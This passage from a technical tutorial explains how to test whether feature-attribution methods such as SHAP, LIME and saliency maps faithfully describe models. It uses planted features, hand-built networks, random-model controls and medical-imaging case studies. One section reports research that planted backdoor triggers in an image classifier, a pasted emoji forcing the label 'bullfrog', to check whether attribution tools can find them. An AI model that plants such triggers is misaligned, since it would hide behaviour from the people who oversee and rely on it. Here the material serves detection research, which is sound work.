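| Slice test | Removal test | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large raw gap | Little change in the fixed model | Confounding, as with the card (0.31 against 0.05) |
| Raw gap near zero | Large change in the fixed model | Effects that cancel, as when C has a coefficient of −0.26 |
| Small gap within strata | Large change in the fixed model | Unrealistic altered inputs |
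| Large gap within strata | Little change in the fixed model | A replacement close to the value most rows already have |
| Large gap within strata | Large change in the fixed model, little loss after retraining | Other features that carry the same information |
| Large gap within strata | Better accuracy after retraining | A feature that misleads the model, through a leak or overfitting |

None of these patterns alone is good evidence against the attribution. The evidence would be stronger if the attribution were near zero for a feature that clearly changes the prediction, both within strata and when you replace it with a realistic value in the original model. Before rejecting the attribution, you would still need to check that it is defined using the same comparison as these tests, and that positive and negative contributions haven't cancelled in an average.

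## Try the test where the right answer is known

When two tests disagree about an attribution, you can't tell from the disagreement which one to believe. You can find out how far to trust each test by running it on models whose use of their inputs you already know. You can also use these models to measure how often the explanation method itself is wrong.

### Count misses and false alarms

1. Start from real rows, so that the features keep their correlations, and build several models on them. Some should use the feature of interest by a known amount, and others should ignore it.
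2. Compute the explanation for each model. Add some explanations that you know are wrong, for example by swapping two columns.
3. Run the slice test on all of them, with the cuts, minimum counts and tolerance that you plan to use later.
4. Count the errors of the explanation method and the errors of the test separately.

In an explanation, a miss is giving little importance to a feature the model uses, and a false alarm is giving importance to a feature the model doesn't use. In a test of explanations, a miss is passing a wrong explanation, and a false alarm is rejecting a correct one.

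The table shows the exercise for three versions of the loan model, each with a different coefficient for the second card. The explanation columns give the gap between slices that each explanation implies.

| Coefficient of C | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation | Raw slice gap | Gap at equal balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| −0.26 | −0.26 | 0 | 0 | −0.26 |

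The raw-slice test rejects all three correct explanations and passes all three wrong ones. The wrong ones are the hardest kind for it to catch, because each matches the raw gap. Comparing applicants with the same balance judges all six correctly. If the bank had handed out cards by lottery, having a card would be independent of balance and raw slices would also judge all six correctly, so a trial on independent features would have made the raw test look reliable.

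A handful of cases can't establish a low error rate. If a test catches 20 wrong explanations out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The test would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that limit down to 5%.

The known answer also has to be about the model, not the data. Suppose one column records a borrower's cash flow including a seasonal swing, and another records only the swing. A good model subtracts the second column from the first, although the swing on its own is unrelated to default. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and several other methods for giving credit to suppressors. The criticism is fair if you want to know which features are associated with the outcome, but the model does use the column, so a benchmark that counted this credit as a false alarm would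 penalise faithful explanations.

### Make an accurate model depend on a planted feature

Adding a telltale feature to the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A model trained on it was accurate from the animal alone and also from the background alone, so there was no reason to expect a correct attribution to highlight only the background. Their own construction takes away the model's alternatives:

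1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, on average.
2. Plant a feature that goes with the new labels, such as a watermark on every positive image.
3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on held-out data. If it clearly beats max(r, 1 − r), it must be using the planted feature.

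With r = 0.5, the new labels are coin tosses and only the planted feature can predict them. A model without it would have about a 0.3% chance of getting 60% or more of 200 test cases right. The same construction works for tables. You could toss a coin for each loan applicant's outcome and add a column that matches the coin.

The absence of a planted feature can also be informative. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom, a model can classify every image using only the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count credit as correct anywhere a manipulation could have changed the image.

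The accuracy bound proves that the model uses the planted feature, but not that it uses only that feature. Other features could still change the model's score without changing the predicted class. The construction therefore gives better evidence that an attribution method has missed a feature the model uses than that it has credited one the model doesn't use.

The image experiments used 100 networks, trained to separate pairs of similar bird species after the labels were randomised and changes such as watermarks, blur or shifted hues were planted in the images. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all the attribution should lie in the altered region, but none of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for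 a random map. The methods also detected a watermark more easily than its absence, so they could mislead someone about the reason for a negative prediction.

They also varied r, so that the original features became useful again. For a perfectly accurate model, a Shapley division of the accuracy gives the planted feature at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 0.7 when r = 0.8. Many of the maps gave it less. This is weaker evidence against the maps, because the bound applies to shares of the model's accuracy, while the maps show shares of a prediction.

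For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. They trained networks with attention, a mechanism that weights the words before combining them. People often read those weights as attributions. The first network was over 97% accurate but put only 8.6% of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. One likely reason is that the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes the weights.

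In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review were correlated with the label, not those in the second half. The first network trained this way concentrated its attention on the right articles, which alone would have looked like a success. But over 11 training runs, the average share of attention on those articles was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

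Rationale models, which select some of a review's words and classify it from those words alone, did better. When articles were the only clue, nearly all versions selected almost exactly the right words. When decoys were present, the models still selected almost only articles, but some versions included decoys and left out articles that mattered.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, researchers train models that must use certain known features and check that the planned explanation method highlights those features.

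### Train in a known mistake

Another way to know the answer is to teach the model a specific error. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) pick two words at random and give every training review that contains both the label that is less common among those reviews. They train a classifier on the altered data and continue only if it follows the rule in at least 90% of the affected cases. They then explain its predictions on test reviews whose labels the rule has flipped, and count how many of the two words appear among each explanation's top features.

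Sippy and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy method on three sets of reviews. The greedy method looks for the words whose removal changes the output most. It was the best or among the best on most black-box models, although LIME and SHAP beat it on decision trees. This surprised the researchers because the greedy method doesn't consider interactions. But the rule requires both words, so removing either one breaks it, which is ideal for a method based on removal. If either word had been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, and the greedy method could have missed both.

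Correlated words could also make the comparison unfair. If two words always occur together, the model may learn the rule from the one that the experimenters didn't choose, and a faithful explanation would lose points. Sippy and colleagues answer that this affects every explanation method equally, so it averages out over many random rules. For two methods that each pick between the two words at random, they calculate that the chance of the same method being unlucky in all n runs is 1 in 4ⁿ.

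That is the chance of being unlucky every time, which is much smaller than the chance of being unlucky overall. With five runs, which they used for each combination of dataset and model, a given method would finish behind an equally good rival 38% of the time. Perfect twins are an extreme case, though, and the highest correlation between words in their datasets was 0.62. They recommend the scores only for comparing methods, not as absolute measures of faithfulness.

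### Write the model by hand

Training always leaves some doubt about what the model learned. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that classified every training image correctly but used only the planted objects near the edge of the image and ignored the equally informative ones in the centre. An explanation that highlighted only the edge objects would have been faithful, but a benchmark that required both to be highlighted would have penalised it. The bound from Zhou and colleagues shows that a model uses the planted feature, but not which parts of it.

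Real models may differ in the same way. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify heart recordings, trained on the same data with different random seeds. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attributions was only 0.52. We can't tell from the correlation whether the networks relied on different parts of the signal or the attributions were unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights themselves. Their main network identifies the most common of several colours in an image by counting pixels. It is built from a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers, the expression

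max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1)

is 0 when x is at most i and 1 when x is larger. Subtracting the version for i = N from the version for i = N − 1 leaves 1 only if x equals N. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise an exact colour, and later layers add up the matching pixels. One of their networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the output, and every background pixel is irrelevant.

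They scored each method by how well its attributions overlapped with the relevant pixels and set the pass mark at 0.5 out of 1:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for networks | Passes if you ignore the signs; fails on positive or negative contributions alone |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how the software divides the image into segments |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Pass with the true background colour as the replacement value; fail with black |
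| GradCAM, IBA and ExPerturb, which produce smooth maps | Pass for positive contributions, the only kind they report |

The true background was almost black, with each colour channel at 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Replacing it with pure black was enough to turn a pass into a fail.

The hand-built network can also be used to check other tests. Zhang and colleagues made a version that behaves erratically on unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The correlation between the insertion test's ranking of methods and the true ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.02, and the deletion test's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This supports the concern about unfamiliar inputs in removal tests, and shows that the rankings were far from perfect even without the erratic behaviour.

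A pass shows only that the method worked on this network, while a single failure disproves a claim that it works on every network of this kind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. The results may therefore not carry over, particularly for methods that depend on a network's internal gradients.

### Use trained models with readable terms

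You can train an additive model on real data and still read off what each part contributes. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explainers on such models and on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. On three real tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. The error is cosine distance, where 0 means the attributions have the correct proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the truth. On the generated formulas, every method did worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

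Carmichael and Scheirer compare an interaction with attributions for single features by adding up the attributions of all the features it connects. In the variant of the loan model that adds 0.40 only for applicants with both features, the comparison would therefore use the sum of C and H. Swapping the two attributions wouldn't change the score, so the test can't show whether an explanation divides an interaction correctly.

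Some of the errors may reflect different definitions. Partial dependence did badly, with errors of up to 0.821, even though it recovers every term up to a constant when the model has no interactions. A correct curve can look wrong if the constants don't match.

### Measure the answer on the trained model

A third option is to train the model without requiring it to learn a particular rule, then measure the true importance of each part afterwards. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) proposes this for tables, time series and black-and-white images. It defines the true importance of a part as the model's output with the part minus its output without it. This depends only on the model's behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the model has learned the intended rule. The images are silhouettes of artificial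 birds, and the design includes birds with missing parts in the training data so that removing a wing doesn't create an unfamiliar input.

Their table has three features, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and about 4 million rows. To measure a feature's importance, they lower it by one step of 0.01 and record the change in the output of a trained network. They then rescale the true and estimated importances and measure how much they overlap, with a maximum of 1:

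| Method | Overlap with the measured answer |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE, a method based on rules | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient's success is less impressive than it looks, because a gradient measures almost exactly what the benchmark tests, the effect of a very small step. For the model x₁ + x₂ and a row with values 0.1 and 0.9, one step down in either feature has the same effect, so the "true" shares are 0.5 each. SHAP with a baseline of zero, the setting used for this table, correctly gives 0.1 and 0.9, but it would score only 0.6. The table therefore mostly shows which methods measure the same thing as the benchmark.

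The other two experiments remove whole parts, which is less favourable to gradients. No method scored above 0.38 on the images or 0.53 on the time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method does consistently well across types of data, which is safer than relying on the ranking in any one table.

### Controls with random models

Instead of planting a feature, another test removes everything the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two controls of this kind for saliency maps in 2018. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels. If the maps barely change in either case, they can't reflect what the original network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the maps still looked plausible after the weights were randomized.

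Passing these controls is weak evidence of faithfulness. If a bug swaps C's and H's attributions in the loan example, the swapped attributions still change whenever the coefficients do, so they pass. Failing is also hard to interpret. With two features, half of all random models will rank H above C, just as the original does. A random image network still responds to edges, so a map that highlights edges could accurately describe both networks. Comparing the full attributions over many random models is more informative than comparing one pair of pictures.

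The title of the paper by Méloux and colleagues refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for testing many regions at once. Méloux and colleagues did something similar with the language model BERT, giving it random weights and passing 300 film-review sentences through it. Several patterns in its internal activity were significantly correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted this better than chance.

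Méloux and colleagues rely on the 2018 work for feature attributions, which this demonstration doesn't cover. The correlations may be real, because a random network still carries information about which words it received, and words predict sentiment. The mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. They propose comparing any finding with the same analysis of randomised networks, which they describe as a very low bar.

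A good way to check a faithfulness test is to compare one model's predictions with attributions computed from another. This is better than using a random model with its own attributions. Exact SHAP values describe a random model as faithfully as a trained one, so a good test should pass both. If the real pair agrees better than all of 99 mismatched pairs, the p-value is 0.01. A test that passes most of the mismatched pairs doesn't distinguish a model's own attributions from another model's.

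### Theorems about what attributions can't tell you

Even a correct attribution may not answer the question someone has. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some common methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves when a feature changes. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear means that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of the attributions for each model.

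An example with one feature shows why. Suppose savings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two models both give a score of 0.40 when savings are outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55. Inside that range, model A's score rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.55, while model B's falls steadily from 0.55 to 0.45. Both models have an average score of 0.41, and both give a score of 0.50 to an applicant with savings of 0.50. For that applicant, SHAP attributes 0.09 to savings in both models, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 0.10.

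If this applicant saves slightly more, the score rises in model A and falls in model B. Anyone who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models, so they will be right about one and wrong about the other, which is no better than guessing. Neither attribution is wrong, because 0.09 is the distance from the average score.

The theorem applies only to classes of models that can change their predictions near one row without changing them much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, you can divide a SHAP value by the feature's difference from its mean and recover the coefficient exactly.

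Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which gives the right answer for a small change. It can still mislead about a larger one. In model A, raising savings from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers the score to 0.40, although the gradient is positive.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they fail for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the problem also occurs in neural networks trained on real data, but how often it arises depends on the model and the question. Many attributions taken together can still be informative. In the example, SHAP values for applicants with savings between 0.45 and 0.55 would rise in model A and fall in model B, so a dependence plot with enough rows in that range would distinguish the two models.

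Once the question is specific, it is often simpler to test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For the applicant above, two runs are enough, one at 0.50 and one at 0.52. This is the earlier paired change applied to a single row.

More recently, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argued in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of another. If a balance appears in both dollars and euros, one training run may rely on the dollars and the next on the euros, so a faithful ranking has to change between runs. They checked their proofs with software, which is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions fit a particular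 model. The instability doesn't matter to a bank that only wants to explain its current model. It does matter for planted-feature tests that train many models, because some models may rely on a near-duplicate of the planted feature, and a faithful explanation would then seem to have missed the planted one.

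## Test features that are not columns in a table

The loan model takes the second card as an input, so you can change it and run the model again. A model that reads chest X-rays takes only pixels as inputs, but people want to know whether it relies on things like a tube in the patient's chest or the make of the scanner. No single pixel corresponds to either. You can still slice on such a property, but someone has to label it first:

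1. Record for each image or text whether it has the property. The people who label it shouldn't see the model's predictions.
2. Compare the model's average score with and without the property.
3. Match the two slices on other labelled properties, either with strata as before or by picking the most similar case without the property for each case that has it.
4. Where possible, edit the property in or out of each case and run the model on both versions.

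Labelling errors make the gap look too small. If half the images have the property and one label in ten is wrong in each half, the measured gap is 80% of the true gap.

Matching also matters when you compare a model's performance between groups of patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that an apparent gap may come from differences in the groups' diagnoses, so it samples the same combinations of findings and labels for every group.

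Editing the feature in the input gives the best evidence, as long as nothing else changes. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes a study of a skin-cancer classifier in which researchers had the same photographs with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting significantly changed how likely the classifier was to call a lesion cancerous. In another case, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This is weaker evidence, because it is a single image and crude recolouring can change more than skin colour.

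You can compare an edit with an attribution by adding up the attributions of the pixels that show the property and checking whether the total matches the change in the score. This works for a tube but not for blur or brightness, which have no region of their own.

### Why confounding is harder to rule out

In a table, every possible confounder is one of the model's inputs. A labelled property is not an input, and the model may be responding to something unlabelled that accompanies it. Suppose the bank's model reads letters from applicants, and you label whether each letter mentions a second card. People with several cards might also write more about late payments. If nobody labelled late payments, matching on every recorded property could still leave confounding.

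Sani and colleagues simulated this problem with black-and-white images of circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars. Their classifier used only the two kinds of bar, but they left horizontal bars out of the labels. According to the formulas that generated the images, a horizontal bar appears in about 72% of images with a triangle and 25% of those without, so triangles are correlated with the predictions even though the classifier ignores them. Matching on vertical bars would only roughly halve that difference.

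The circles made it possible to detect the mistake because they made triangles more likely but had no connection with the bars. If triangles affected the prediction, images with circles would get different predictions on average, and they didn't. Sani and colleagues used FCI, an algorithm that tests which variables are independent and looks for causal explanations that fit, including ones with unrecorded causes. It correctly identified an unrecorded cause shared by the triangles and the predictions. It listed the vertical bar only as a possible cause of the prediction because it couldn't rule out confounding.

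This approach needs a variable that serves the same role as the circles, and enough data for the independence tests to be reliable. Sani and colleagues also applied it to a pneumonia classifier, using 239 chest X-rays and seven findings extracted from radiologists' reports. When they resampled the data, the algorithm fairly consistently identified three of the findings as causes or possible causes of the prediction, but it often couldn't distinguish between the two.

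### Hip fractures and hospital scanners

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. It predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. Models trained on the same image features could identify the scanner almost perfectly. Facts about the hospital's process, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image.

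A model could therefore do well without detecting any fractures. To check, Badgeley and colleagues built four test sets, each with 207 images showing a fracture and about as many without one. They chose the images without a fracture to resemble the fracture cases more and more closely:

| Images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
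| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. A model that detected the fracture itself should still have done well on that set. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's model, trained on X-rays from Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match on in that dataset, but the result suggests that matching doesn't by itself make fractures undetectable.

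The test is good evidence that nearly all of the New York model's success came from the matched variables or from things that varied with them, but it doesn't identify which ones. Matching on the patient variables also happened to even out the odds of fracture between the two main scanners, so part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanner. Matching on the scanner alone would have helped separate these explanations.

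The model was also fairly crude. It reduced each image to ten numbers computed from the features of a network trained on everyday photographs. The model of the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A better network might have learned to detect fractures from the same images.

If the model was relying on a marker near the edge of the film, a saliency map might have revealed it quickly, whereas matching can't show which object the model relies on. But scanners can also differ in contrast and texture across the whole image, including the bones. If the model was relying on those differences, a map that highlighted the hip joint would have looked reassuring even though the model was responding to the scanner.

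### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled those in the test set by whether they had one.

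The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was worse at detecting untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

This comparison shows where the model fails, which matters whatever the reason, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the drain. Cases with drains could be easier to recognise for other reasons, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected them to have more accurate labels. They also found the pattern and measured it in the same test set, which tends to exaggerate a gap. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, though.

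A more direct test would take people without pneumothorax and compare the model's scores for those with and without a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that the drain labels for this collection don't cover images without pneumothorax. It instead uses a second collection of X-rays to examine a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women. The gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001) but not after balancing the data on drains (p > 0.1). The paper concludes that much of the gap arose because models used drains as a shortcut. This is plausible, but a gap can be real without being significant, so the size of the remaining gap matters more than its p-value.

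A drain is visible and has a definite position, so a saliency map is more likely to expose it than to expose a difference between scanners. If many maps had highlighted the drain, someone might have suspected the problem without reviewing the errors. But the drain runs into the space that holds the trapped air, so a highlight there could mean the model used either. Sani and colleagues found the same ambiguity in LIME and SHAP maps of birds, where you can't tell from a highlighted body whether the wing's shape or its pattern mattered. The maps also couldn't have shown how often the model would miss untreated patients. Painting out the drain and running the model again would have measured the drain's effect better.

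### Properties that nobody labelled

Someone has to think of a property before anyone can label it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find slices automatically by grouping images according to the model's internal features. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error group and 84% of a low-error group, so a person looking through the groups would probably have noticed the drains. The method was much less useful on a set of bone X-rays, where metal implants, for example, appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

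*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why grouping may fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. As a result, the network's internal features may not separate images by that variation, even when it affects performance.

*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) groups images using features weighted by GradCAM, a saliency method. These groups can suggest properties worth labelling, but they can't be used to test GradCAM independently, because its own maps helped create them.

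### Can a saliency map reveal a shortcut?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty and trained a model to predict developmental stage. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if adding it changed the prediction less than 10% of the time.

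They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the tag: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Model ignores the tag: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Image without a tag: one model's map against the other's | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

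The maps resembled the tag only somewhat less when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew to look for it.

The last row covers a person who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this person. This conclusion seems right for Guided Backprop, whose maps barely differ between the two models. It is less clear for the other methods, because a similarity of 0.37 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal models would be.

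In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) show that a heatmap's similarity to the correct map can be a misleading measure. In one test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity. They propose training a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model uses a shortcut. For each of three shortcuts in drawings of simple shapes, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't. On models not used to train it, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

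Heatmaps therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often can't see. But Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of each shortcut, so their result doesn't show that anyone could use heatmaps to find a shortcut they hadn't thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants were warned about possible shortcuts. The only group with a median below 3 was warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of maps. Like labelled slices, concept scores require someone to name the property in advance.

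*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted triggers in an image classifier. For one trigger, the researchers pasted a smiley emoji into about one training image in 3,000 and labelled those images "bullfrog". Afterwards, pasting the emoji into new images made the classifier output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They blurred the edges of pasted patches so that the network wouldn't just learn to respond to sharp borders. The same precaution is sensible when you edit images for a test.

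They then ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger and measured how well each attribution map correlated with the trigger's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

This is a poor result, but the scoring is strict. A person could notice the emoji from a map that covers only part of it. Some triggers, such as a green star, also work only when the picture contains a particular object, such as a wallet. A faithful map should then highlight the wallet as well, which would lower its correlation with the star. The choice of score also matters because a trigger covers only about 8% of the image, so a blank map would do well on a score that counted the share of pixels marked correctly.

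Casper and colleagues point out that methods based on a dataset can't find a trigger that appears nowhere in it. Slicing has the same limit. Casper and colleagues also tested tools that generate images to provoke a particular answer from a model. These tools did better than saliency maps without being given any images of the trigger, but they still had much room for improvement.

### Directions inside a language model

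A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation measures how strongly it is present. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

You can slice on a feature by comparing the language model's output on texts where the feature is active with its output on texts where it isn't. Other features are often active in the same texts, so confounding is likely. But editing is easier than with images, because you can change one activation and run the rest of the model from there.

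Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used this kind of edit to test SHAP. They worked with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features:

1. Compute the features' activations at the end of sentences from film reviews.
2. Train a probe, a classifier that predicts from these activations whether the sentence is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.
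3. Compute each feature's SHAP attribution for the probe and average it over 2,000 sentences.
4. Raise the feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measure how much this shifts the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

They compared attributions with effects for 116 features, which were those that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table shows the rank correlations, first ignoring signs and then including them:

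| Score given to each feature | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only the two SHAP correlations for size and the correlation of 0.410 were significant after correcting for the number of tests. Correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 are weak, accounting for 7% or 8% of the variation in the ranks.

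The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems, because step 3 averages the attributions. For a linear probe, SHAP measures each activation from the background average, so each feature's attributions average nearly zero over many typical sentences. The same happens in the loan model, where C's attribution is −0.02 for 600 people and 0.03 for 400, which averages exactly zero. For the probe, the sign of the average depends on how the 100 background sentences happened to differ from the 2,000 others, so the test could have failed even if SHAP was right about every sentence. The neural network's attributions needn't cancel so completely, but averaging probably caused a similar problem there.

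Results from individual sentences support this explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed took 100 sentences, set active features to zero one at a time, and compared the effects with that sentence's attributions. The average correlation for direction was low, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, but averaged attributions did much worse on the same features, at −0.311 and −0.438.

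The correlation for size might also be partly an artefact. In the main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature in proportion to its usual activation, and features with larger activations tend to have larger attributions too. This could produce some correlation even if SHAP ranked the features badly. As a check, they also tried raising features by the same amount, but with only 20 features.

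Another difficulty is that SHAP explained the probe, but the effects were measured in GPT-2. The probe might rely on a feature that hardly affects whether GPT-2 prefers "wonderful", so a faithful explanation of the probe could fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because people who use these attributions want to learn about the language model. To test whether SHAP was faithful to the probe, you would change the same features and measure how the probe's output changes.

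On the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much more closely than any of them matched the measured effects. The rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore warn against treating such agreement as evidence of faithfulness.

They also edited the text itself, deleting the only sentiment word from some sentences and adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to others that had none. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. They then tested how well attributions separated randomly chosen features from those whose activations had changed. SHAP's AUC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing.

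Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The word's position may also matter, because they measured activations at the end of the sentence, where the inserted word always appears, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Repeating the deletion test with sentiment words at the end of a sentence would help separate the two explanations.

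## Do not read an attribution plot as causal evidence

All the tests so far compare an attribution with a model. An attribution can pass them all and still mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose the bank's scores match real default rates exactly, and among people with the same balance, those with a second card default 5 percentage points more often. This could happen even if cards have no effect on repayment. If losing a job raises the risk of default by 25 points, and recent job loss is 20 points more common among people with a second card, a model without employment data will learn a coefficient of 0.05 for the card. The attribution would be faithful and the model accurate, but closing the card wouldn't help anyone repay.

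### Bug reports and subscription renewals

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the SHAP documentation, simulate a company that wants to keep its subscribers. They generated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, to predict from eight features who would renew. They wrote the formulas themselves, so they know the true effects. The log odds of renewal are 7 times a sum that includes

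0.18 × need + 0.08 × usage + 0.10 × economy + 0.05 × discount + 0.005 × sales calls + 0.015 × interactions

The rest of the sum is a term for the time since the last upgrade, a small penalty for bugs the customer encountered, a constant and some noise. Ad spend has a coefficient of zero, and the number of bugs reported doesn't appear. The model isn't given the customer's need for the product or the number of bugs they encountered.

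| Feature | True effect on renewal | SHAP plot | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Falls | Customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
| Bugs reported | None | Rises | Customers who need the product more report more bugs |
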